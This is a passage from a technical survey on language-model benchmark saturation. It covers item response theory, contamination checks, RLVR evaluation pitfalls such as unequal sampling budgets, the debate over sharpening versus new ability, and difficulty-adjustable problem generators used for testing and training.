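$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is 98% when ability is 3.9 units higher.

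Suppose that a model improves by half a unit. On a question that it used to solve half the time, its chance rises from 50% to 62%. On one that it solved 98% of the time, the chance rises only to 98.8%. The result of an easy question is also less noisy, but this doesn't make up for the smaller change. For a small improvement in ability, the chance of success rises by $p(1-p)$ per unit, while the standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

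$$I = p(1-p),$$

which statisticians call the Fisher information of the question.

A question that the model solves half the time gives 0.25 units of information about its ability, and one that it solves 98% of the time gives 0.0196. Information adds up over independent questions, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes, so about 13 of the easy questions give as much information as one of the hard ones. A test of 500 questions that the model solves 98% of the time each measures its ability only as precisely as 39 questions that it solves half the time. No other 500-question test with an average score of 98% gives more information. If the model always solves 490 of the questions and never solves the other ten, the average is the same but the information is close to zero.

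Questions that are far too hard for a model are as uninformative as those that are far too easy, so the most useful questions change as models improve. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, changed drastically over a simulated rise in ability. Adaptive tests therefore choose questions to suit the model. The method in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative unused question. With questions chosen this way, the percentage of correct answers no longer estimates the score on the whole test, so the evaluator has to report the estimated ability instead. An adaptive test is also limited to the questions that have already been written. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume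 that the cost of writing questions at the level of the best models grows at an increasing rate as models improve, because few people can write them.

Estimates of how many benchmark questions are still informative depend on how precisely the questions' difficulty is known. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks with a more elaborate version of the model. At the ability of the strongest language model, 88% of the questions carried almost no information, but averaging over the uncertainty in their difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%. The two estimates differ so much because the data cover only 12 language models, several of them from 2023. If all 12 solve a question, it is easy for them, but the data are not enough to estimate how easy.

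The same analysis found that only two of the 66 pairs of models were clearly different. That count is probably too low, because the ordinary standard error of a score on 29,309 independent questions is at most 0.3 points. A subset of the most informative questions reproduced the full ranking no better than a random subset. Item response theory explains well why easy questions stop being useful, but estimates for single questions need results from many more models.

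The same $p(1-p)$ governs how much a model can learn from a problem in RLVR, so a question stops being useful for testing a model and for training it at about the same time. *LearnAlign* (2025) uses $p(1-p)$ to choose training problems, much as an adaptive test uses it to choose questions.

The one useful exception is a problem that one leading model always solves and another never does. It separates the two models perfectly, but neither can learn from its own attempts at it. This is possible because $p$ in training is a single model's success rate over repeated attempts, whereas in the Rasch model it is the success rate expected at a given level of ability. Maintainers who record several attempts per question can look for such problems.

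### When to retire a test

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a system that retires benchmarks automatically. It weights each of 452 public benchmarks by the product of three numbers: the spread of the ten best scores from the past year, the share of recent models that have a score, and how new those models are. As the leading models converge, the spread shrinks and the benchmark stops counting. This is practical for a large collection, but the system doesn't compare the spread with the standard error, so a very small benchmark can keep its weight because of noise.

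The maintainer of a single test can be more exact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose this is three points. The test is worth keeping while two conditions hold:

- 2.8 times the paired standard error of the gap between the leading models is no more than three points.
- The best score is at least three points below the highest score that correct work can earn.

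If only the first condition fails, more questions or more attempts will help. If the second fails, the test needs harder questions, because no future model can lead by three points. In the example where two models score 98% and 95% on 500 questions, the paired standard error of 0.99 satisfies the first condition, since 2.8 times 0.99 is just under three. But the best model has only two points left to gain, so the test is due for replacement even though it still separates the two models.

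A test can no longer identify a better model once the leader fails too few questions. Suppose that a new model solves some of the questions the leader failed and fails none that the leader solved. If the two were equally good, five questions on which they differed would all favour the same model 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. So with one attempt per question and the usual 5% significance threshold, the leader must have at least six failures left, however long the test is. On 500 problems from MATH, the best model in the data of Akhtar and colleagues scored 99.2%, which is four failures, so even a perfect score would not be significantly better.

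Sometimes a test saturates because models have mastered the task. If the questions represent the task well, the answer keys are right and the leading models also solve new questions of the same kind, there is no reason to make the test harder just to spread the scores out again. Evaluators can keep using it to check that later models haven't lost the skill, and use a different test to compare the leading models.

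Mastery also depends on how many failures the user can accept. A model that answers all 500 questions correctly may still fail up to about 0.6% of the time, at 95% confidence. That rate may be good enough for homework help but not for software that runs unattended thousands of times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no failures. These questions should be ordinary examples of the task, not harder ones.

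## Finding out why a score rose

Making a test harder is the right response to saturation only if scores rose because models reason better. If a model did better because it had more attempts, the evaluator should correct the procedure. If the questions were in its training data, new questions of the same difficulty may be enough. Readers can seldom tell from published scores which of these happened. Deveci and Ataman concede that it is generally unknown whether the benchmarks they counted became saturated because models improved or because questions leaked.

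Tu and colleagues describe three things that can inflate a reported gain: more attempts for the trained model than for its baseline, a greater tendency to answer, and contamination. An evaluator can check for all three before writing harder questions.

### Unequal attempts and settings

Researchers call the number of attempts per question the sampling budget. A model with a larger budget than its baseline will score higher even if training taught it nothing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after training it with GRPO. These are its scores on 500 problems from MATH:

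| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 74.4% | 97.2% |

The trained model scores 40 points higher than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but only one point higher when each gets 256. Comparing the original model with one attempt to the trained model with 256 would give a gain of 63 points. A reader can check for this by plotting pass@k for both models over the same range of $k$, with the same prompts and settings.

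Two groups repeated published evaluations under matched conditions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025) averaged ten runs per model on AIME, and Tu and colleagues averaged 32. The table shows three models that developers trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been trained to imitate R1's solutions.

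| Model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, ten runs | AIME 2024, 32 runs | AIME 2025, ten runs | AIME 2025, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 30.3% | 30.5% |

Open-RS3 lost practically all of its gain. Its published score is 17 points above the ten-run average, nearly four times the standard deviation between runs, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain it. Different settings, or reporting the best of several results, probably contributed. DeepScaleR kept a gain of six to eight points in both years, which is good evidence of a real improvement. STILL-3 gained six points in one group's evaluation and 0.3 in the other's, which shows how imprecise a test of 30 problems is.

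Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores moved by up to 15 points when they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different hardware.

The baseline needs to be measured as carefully as the trained model. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B using prompts without worked examples, which base models often answer in the wrong format. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and measured 64.6% for the same base model on the same problems. The 40-point gain would be about ten points against that baseline.

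Reinforcement learning still produced some large gains when it started from raw pretrained models. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 83.9% on the MATH problems and rose from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore conclude only that most of the published gains on top of the R1 imitation models were noise, not that reinforcement learning fails.

### Answering more questions

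A model can also raise its score by answering questions that it used to leave blank, because most tests score a wrong answer the same as a missing one. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets half of them right, for a score of 30%. After training, it answers all 1,000. It still gets half of the first 600 right, and it guesses 15% of the other 400 correctly. Its score rises to 36%, although it is no better at the questions it was already answering.

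Researchers can check this by comparing accuracy only on the questions that both models answered, as Tu and colleagues did with factual questions. The standard version of Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left only 63, but accuracy on the shared questions went from 17.4% to 17.1%. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 left 81, while accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so R1 was more accurate as well as answering more questions.

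This attempt inflation also occurs without reinforcement learning. A version of the 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate written reasoning left just 76 questions unanswered. The check matters most for tests that let a model decline to answer, and evaluators can make it routine by publishing the number of unanswered questions next to every score.

### Leaked questions

To look for contamination, Tu and colleagues showed models only the first part of each question and had them write the rest, including the answer. With 80% of the question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the 500 MATH problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems, which were released after the model. A Llama model from Meta correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH problems.

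Part of this contrast comes from difficulty, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only about 7% of the AIME 2025 problems even when given the whole question. The results with shorter openings are more convincing, because Qwen3-14B still answered 30% of the MATH problems correctly when given only the first 40% of each question. That is hard to explain unless the model had been trained on those problems. The Qwen models had no clear advantage over Llama at completing the text of a set of factual questions, so they aren't simply better at guessing how a question ends.

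This probe works on text that a model has memorized. RLVR leaves less of a trace because it never trains a model to reproduce a fixed text. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate given answers, and *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that it left a much stronger trace of MATH test questions than RLVR did. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) could still detect RLVR training questions by comparing the model with its earlier version, because its success rate and way of answering had changed on those questions. This method requires the earlier version, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

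A developer can also hide contamination unintentionally. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a model has learned test questions through supervised training, further reinforcement learning on clean questions makes the contamination harder to detect but leaves the score inflated. Failing to detect contamination is therefore weak evidence that the data were clean.

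New questions are the better check, provided that the evaluator allows for differences in difficulty. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Oat-Zero and LIMR, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained seven and ten points over it on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, Oat-Zero gained 0.1 points and LIMR lost 0.9, which the researchers call overfitting. The 2025 problems may simply be harder, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 problems and 8.7% on the 2025 ones. But DeepScaleR made similar gains on both sets, which shows that a real improvement can carry over to new questions.

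### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a check on the benchmark itself. They train one copy of a model on the benchmark's training questions and another copy, the oracle, on the test questions. Both copies then take the test. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are their scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

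After reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.72% on the test questions. A copy trained on the test questions themselves scored 91.87%. The gap, as a share of the second score, is $(91.87-91.72)/91.87 = 0.16\%$. On MATH, the gap was −0.05%. Supervised training produced gaps of 4.7% on GSM8K and 34.6% on MATH, where the copy trained on the training questions scored 42.0% and the copy trained on the test questions scored 64.2%. Reinforcement learning also produced small gaps with a Llama model, with the algorithm from *DAPO*, and on medical and logic questions.

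Chen and colleagues report that a model trained on the test questions does no better on them than a model that was not. They conclude that keeping test questions out of training no longer makes a test informative. They think this is because the benchmarks' training and test questions are too similar.

A rival explanation is that models memorize very little during reinforcement learning. The reward for each attempt is a single bit, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question in each of five passes through the data, so the oracle received at most 25 bits about any test question. It learned nothing from a group of five wrong answers, and it was never shown the correct answer, as it would be every time in supervised training.

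Their results support this explanation. The untrained model scored 68.8% on MATH, and reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves raised this only to 74.0%. A method that memorized well would have come close to 100%. The 34.6% gap between the two supervised copies is also a poor standard of comparison, because supervised training left both scoring below the untrained model.

But long enough reinforcement learning can raise scores more on the problems used in training than on new ones. Yue and colleagues split a set of competition problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and recorded single-attempt scores on both during a longer run.

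| Training steps | Training problems | Unseen problems | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | – |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 4% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 19% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 33% |

Here one model answers two sets of problems, whereas the Oracle Performance Gap compares two models on one set. The two sets were equally hard at the start, so the last column still measures the advantage of having trained on a problem. The model had gone through its training problems about ten times by step 150 and about 29 times by step 450. The gap grew from 4% to 33% while the benchmark and the algorithm stayed the same.

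A gap near zero after five passes therefore mostly reflects the training and doesn't show that a benchmark is no longer useful. The gap would also be near zero if the training questions had taught the skill so well that seeing the test questions added nothing. Nor does the gap measure how well a benchmark distinguishes between models, because it compares two copies of the same model. Maintainers who use it should compute it at several training lengths and report how much both copies improved over the untrained model.

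### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues add three tests of whether a gain extends beyond familiar questions. For the first, they trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, each on one level of difficulty. Average scores over all levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on the hardest level the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52% and the copy trained on the hardest scored 64%. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a score for each level, which is sensible because an average can hide such differences.

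It is less clear how much of the 12-point difference reflects better reasoning, because the second copy had trained on the problems used in that comparison. On 40 new problems at the hardest level, training on hard problems raised the score by only one problem, from 50% to 52.5%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 22.5% to 47.5%. Each level had too few problems to establish whether the skill carries over to new ones.

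The second test varied the subject matter. Chen and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 problems with similar wording and content, then tested them on five sets of increasingly different problems. The larger model's gain over its untrained version shrank from 7.25 points on the most similar set to 5 on the third, and became a loss of 2.5 on the most different. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each set has only 80 problems, so chance could account for the losses on the most different set. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that training helped mainly on problems similar to the training set.

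In the third test, each problem stated a false rule, such as that addition comes before multiplication, and required the model to follow it. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Reviewers judged about 5% of a sample unsolvable, which is too few to explain the fall. Both models have trouble setting aside familiar rules. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the models on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so the weakness may already have been there.

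### New ability or more reliable answers

Even a gain that passes all these checks can have two explanations. Training may have enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have made the model more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening.

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR only sharpens. In most of their experiments, the trained model solved more problems when given few attempts, but the untrained model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On the 821 unseen problems, 450 steps of training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model also solved. In contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's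 solutions raised its score at every number of attempts.

Guessing can't explain the whole crossover, although many attempts do give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untrained model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one valid solution. They also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every unit test is practically impossible.

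Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, took the objection further by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. A smaller language model judged the reasoning several times per attempt. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the model from *DAPO* scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH and on another competition set, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

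The AIME result is the strongest evidence in this study for new ability, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as correct, and an untrained model that skips steps may fail that standard even when it finds a real solution. They checked only some of the judgments by hand.

They also prove that GRPO favors sound reasoning on average, provided it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, and 90% of the sound attempts and 10% of the others reach the right answer. The average advantage is then +1.46 for a sound attempt and −0.36 for an unsound one. But making sound reasoning more frequent is also a form of sharpening, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute.

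Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a recipe from Nvidia for prolonged reinforcement learning, limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy and resets that copy from time to time. According to Tu and colleagues, ProRL's developers report that it finds solutions that sampling the starting model doesn't reach, with the largest gains on tasks where that model was weak. In Tu and colleagues' matched comparison, the first ProRL model scored 45.6% on AIME 2024 and its successor 51.8%, against 31.2% for the starting model. The gain is real, but sharpening could also produce it, because these are single-attempt scores. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's developers acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

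Longer training evidently isn't enough by itself, since Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell as training continued. A penalty on drifting didn't help them either, as pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

Two papers from 2026 found that training helps a model solve some new problems while it loses the ability to solve others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could solve before training, and it newly solved 5.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in 256 straight attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its starting level.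 They conclude that overtraining on problems the model already solves lowers coverage and can hide new ability in the average.

Chance produces some of this turnover. A problem with a success rate of one in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. If it does, it has a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256, so it can appear to have become solvable even when the model has had no training in between. Researchers can correct for this by sampling the untrained model twice and subtracting the turnover between those samples from the turnover seen after training. The rise in total pass@256 after the restricted training is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the model had failed before.

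Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, still argue that training sharpens what a model already knows. In a 1-billion-parameter model, training raised pass@1 on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 before training as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But pass@256 rose instead of falling, and with only 5.5% of the problems unsolved before training, the test could reveal little new ability. Their second finding is better evidence for their view. Simple classifiers that detected planted errors from the model's internal activity worked no better after training than before, so the model hadn't formed a clearer internal representation of errors.

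Sharpening seems to be the main effect of ordinary training runs on small models, though the models also find some new solutions. There is hardly any public evidence for the largest commercial models, because settling the question would require many attempts at each problem from the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

### What each position means for test design

If RLVR mainly sharpens what models can already do, the problems most likely to become easy are those that current models solve occasionally, so the best way to estimate how long a test will last is to give models many attempts at it. In Yue and colleagues' data, the untrained model failed about 90% of the unseen problems with one attempt but only 31% with 256. Training won't make all the problems solved within 256 attempts easy at once, since pass@1 had reached only 28.3% by the end of the run, but a durable test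 needs problems that models still fail after hundreds of attempts.

If RLVR can also create new ability, a problem left unsolved after 256 attempts will stay hard only for a while, and maintainers would have to repeat the screening for each generation of models. They should also keep a separate score for the problems that earlier models never solved, because the most direct sign of new ability is a rise in that score beyond what repeated sampling of the old model produces.

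If Wen and colleagues are right about unsound reasoning, changing how a saturated test checks answers may matter more than making its questions harder. On the easier training problems, their model's rate of correct answers approached 100%, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Harder problems with short numerical answers would still let models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, especially when evaluators allow many attempts. This is less likely when the answers are long and hard to guess, such as programs checked by thorough unit tests.

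## Using problem generators with a difficulty setting for tests and for training

A problem generator is a program that writes new problems of one type. A maintainer can make the problems harder by changing the difficulty setting, whereas a fixed test can't get harder than its original questions. But developers can use the same program to train their models, and a higher setting may only make the calculations longer.

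### How a generator works

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting as an example. A template holds the fixed wording, roughly "sort these numbers in ascending order", with a gap that a small program fills with random numbers. At a low difficulty setting, the program might draw 7, 2, 9 and 4. The verifier sorts the same numbers with an ordinary sorting routine and accepts only 2, 4, 7, 9, so nobody has to write an answer key. At a higher setting, the program might draw 50 numbers, and nothing else changes. Each draw produces a new problem, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

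Some verifiers don't need to solve the problem. For sudoku, the generator starts from a completed grid and blanks out cells, and the verifier only checks that the model's grid obeys the rules. For integration, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result. Tests can therefore include problems that their own software would take too long to solve.

Zeng and colleagues design each setting so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, someone who can sort five numbers can sort four by adding a fifth that is smaller than the rest and dropping it from the answer. In principle, a higher setting should therefore never be easier, but this design doesn't show whether the extra difficulty comes from reasoning or from length.

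### How far accuracy falls as the setting rises

Reasoning Gym, by Stojanovski and colleagues, contains more than 100 problem generators with adjustable parameters. Some parameters control difficulty directly, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Some change the structure of the problem, such as the depth of a proof, and others change only its style, such as the names of variables. The researchers tested models on one easy and one hard configuration of each generator. On the hard configurations, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 72 points lower on code tasks, 34 lower on graphs, 33 lower on geometry and 26 lower on algorithms. R1 dropped by 62, 30, 12 and 28 points on the same categories. The researchers call this a "difficulty cliff", but with only two configurations they can't tell a sudden drop from a steady decline.

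On the hard configurations, o3-mini averaged 63.5%, R1 averaged 59.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had not trained to reason at length, averaged 40.3%. The hard configurations therefore still separated these models well.

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC; Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents generators for 25 NP-complete problems. A program can check a solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. In 3SAT, one of the 25, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three conditions is met, for example if A is true, B is false or C is true. The difficulty settings are the numbers of variables and clauses. The generator guarantees that a solution exists, and the verifier checks each clause. A random assignment has a seven in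 eight chance of satisfying any one clause, so adding clauses makes a lucky guess less likely.

When Yang and colleagues raised such difficulty settings, the best models of early 2025, including R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 10%. The test therefore leaves room for better models to score higher, but a maintainer can drive almost any model's score towards zero by making the problems big enough.

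In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) set the difficulty of each generator with a single number, which controls properties such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. The number can be fractional. If a setting corresponds to 2.3 variables, the program uses three variables 30% of the time and two otherwise. Outside software, such as theorem provers and planning programs, helps check the answers. In tests with 200 problems per task at each setting, GPT-5 failed more often at setting 5 than at setting 0 on most tasks but not all, so a maintainer has to test every generator before relying on its difficulty number.

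Difficulty levels also aren't comparable between generators. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 generators and raised the level of each as the models mastered it. After 400 steps, some generators had reached level 12 and others were still at level 0. An average score "at level 5" therefore mixes problems of very different difficulty.

Testing at more than two difficulty levels shows more clearly how performance changes with difficulty. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tested agents on 37 tasks in small grid worlds, such as finding a way through a maze, pushing boxes or collecting keys in the right order. The tasks get harder over four levels, from easy to expert, through increases in things like grid size, the number of objects and the number of steps. The table gives the average success rates.

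| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Small networks trained from scratch | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on the tasks | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |

All four agents do worse with each step up in difficulty, and the gaps between them change too. GPT-5 mini leads the ordinary Qwen model by 5 points on easy tasks and by 11 on hard ones. The small networks, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task at one level, beat GPT-5 mini by 11 points on easy tasks but lose to it at every other level. A maintainer who published only the easy scores would therefore rank the small networks above GPT-5 mini, which is wrong for harder tasks. Berseth couldn't afford to test the flagship models, so the table doesn't show how much they could still improve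 at the expert level.

### Training with a setting that moves

With a generator, a trainer can raise the difficulty as the model improves and so keep the reward variance $p(1-p)$ well above zero. Stojanovski and colleagues tried this on a toy task, spelling words backwards. They started with three-letter words and added a letter whenever the model's performance passed 70%. The model learned faster and finished with better results than one that practised on all lengths from the start.

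RLVE trains a model on problems from 400 generators, each with its own difficulty setting. Training starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest open level, the program calculates the model's accuracy there. It opens the next level if accuracy is at least 90% and otherwise restarts the count of attempts. The program draws problems evenly from a window of recent levels, so the easiest levels eventually drop out.

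For their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues started with the second ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia had already trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, and it had almost stopped improving. About 1,100 more GPU-hours of training with RLVE raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points.

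That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moving setting, because RLVE also gave the model 400 new types of problem. Another experiment in RLVE isolates it by training four models on the same 256 generators, either with moving levels or with levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20. The fixed range included every level that the moving version reached, yet the models trained with moving levels did better on types of problem that neither version had practised. When a model was trained on a single generator with only levels 0 and 1, it mastered both and the useful groups of rollouts disappeared.

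Accuracy on unfamiliar problem types also rose as Zeng and colleagues added variety by going from one generator to four, 16 and 256, even though a single generator can produce unlimited problems.

They wrote all 400 generators by hand, because language models working alone produced unclear questions and unreliable verifiers. In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work by starting from programming-contest problems, which already come with correct solutions. A language model wrote code to draw random inputs of a chosen size, and the existing solutions computed the answers. Xu and colleagues rejected a generator if several correct solutions disagreed or if its answers varied too little, which left 2,739 generators.

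After each step $t$, SCALER adjusts a generator's level $d$ by

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \beta\,(a_t - \tau),$$

where $a_t$ is the model's accuracy, $\tau$ is the target accuracy and $\beta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The level can't go below 0 or above the generator's maximum. If the target is 50%, the model scores 75% and $\beta$ is 2, the level rises by half. Unlike in RLVE, it also falls when the model does badly. SCALER keeps 64 generators in use at a time. It replaces one when its level has stopped rising over ten steps, or when the model has failed every problem, or stayed at the maximum level, for five steps. A retired generator may return later, when the model is stronger.

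The table shows average scores on five outside benchmarks after training on different problems.

| Training problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| MATH training questions | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, a large fixed set | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| RLVE | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

SCALER has the highest average for both models, but it leads the next best by only about one point, and the averages come without error margins. Training on ordinary fixed datasets produced most of the improvement. The stronger argument for SCALER is that the larger model was still improving after 1,000 steps, when the runs on fixed datasets had levelled off.

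Both methods assume that each generator has one scale from easy to hard. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, drop that assumption. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The difficulty depends on how many numbers there are, how large they are and how far away the target is, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are hardest. Frontier Learning treats each combination as a level and measures how much the model could still gain there. For a problem with $s$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the measure, which they call regret, is

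$$\rho = 1 - \frac{s}{n} \quad \text{if } s \ge 1, \qquad \rho = 0 \quad \text{if } s = 0.$$

One success in eight rollouts gives a regret of 0.875, four give 0.5, and none or eight give zero. With eight rollouts, expected regret is highest for problems the model solves about 26% of the time, so the method favours harder problems than a trainer who aims for a 50% success rate.

Training mostly uses levels with high average regret, with a bonus for levels the model hasn't tried recently. The program finds new levels either by changing one parameter of a level in use, which Faro and colleagues call mutation, or by picking a combination of parameter values at random.

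The largest gain came on Dice, where the model calculates the exact probability of an outcome from several dice. After 500 steps, Frontier Learning reached 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. It reached 62.5% without the random picks and 33.5% without mutation, so most of the gain came from mutation, which moves training step by step to new settings. On Largest Island, a task about connected regions in a grid, Frontier Learning reached 73.7% against 52.0%. Gains were smaller in the shorter runs, for example 50.9% against 44.7% on Countdown and 45.2% against 41.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

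### Keeping test generators out of training

A generator good enough for testing can also be used for training, because both need a reliable verifier and an endless supply of problems at the right difficulty. Agentick shows how much such training can distort a comparison between models. Berseth released solver programs for all 37 tasks, along with records of their moves for others to train on. The overall score runs from 0 for random play to 1 for the solver. Fine-tuning on 250,000 recorded moves raised Qwen3.5-4B from 0.23 to 0.44, well above the 0.31 of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training. GPT-5 mini still did better on tasks that involve working out an unfamiliar rule or coping with changed conditions, scoring 0.44 against the small model's best of 0.35.

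Berseth used different random seeds for training and testing, so the fine-tuned model hadn't practised on the test layouts. Separate seeds prevent a model from memorizing the answers but still let it practise the type of task. Maintainers who want to measure more than practice need training and test tasks that differ by more than the seed.

One option is to reserve part of the difficulty range for testing. Faro and colleagues excluded the exact configurations in their test from training, but the model could still train on neighbouring ones. A stricter version would reserve everything above a certain level, to find out whether a model trained on problems with up to five dice can solve problems with ten. This works in a laboratory experiment, but it can't stop an outside developer who has the code from training a model on the reserved levels.

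Holding out whole families of tasks is a harder test of whether a skill carries over. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their 400 generators out of training in these experiments and used 50 problems from each for testing. The held-out families have to require different methods from the training families, because training on one kind of grid puzzle may prepare a model well for another.

Training can also raise scores on problem families the model did not train on. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on algorithm tasks, and its algebra score rose from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on algebra, however, lowered the model's score from 6.5% to 4.2% on a set of visual patterns written as text. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, so some of the gains may come from giving answers in a form the verifier could read. Any further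 gain on an unfamiliar family is the kind of improvement a reasoning test should detect.

A maintainer can also seal the generator by keeping its code and settings private and drawing new problems for each evaluation. A leaked problem then does less harm than it would on a fixed private test, because the next evaluation won't use it. But a developer who has seen a few examples can write a similar generator, and SCALER turned thousands of existing problems into generators with little human work. Sealing therefore probably delays targeted training without preventing it, though none of these studies measured the length of the delay.

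However the training and test problems are separated, it helps to also run tests from outside the generator. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. On MATH, the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while the Llama model rose from 45.1% to 46.2%, which could be chance. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. RLVE and SCALER also improved scores on outside benchmarks, so the benefits of training on generated problems can carry over. But if a model gains 30 points on a generator's problems and almost nothing elsewhere, the gain more likely comes from practice on that type of task than from better reasoning in general.

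### More reasoning or just more work

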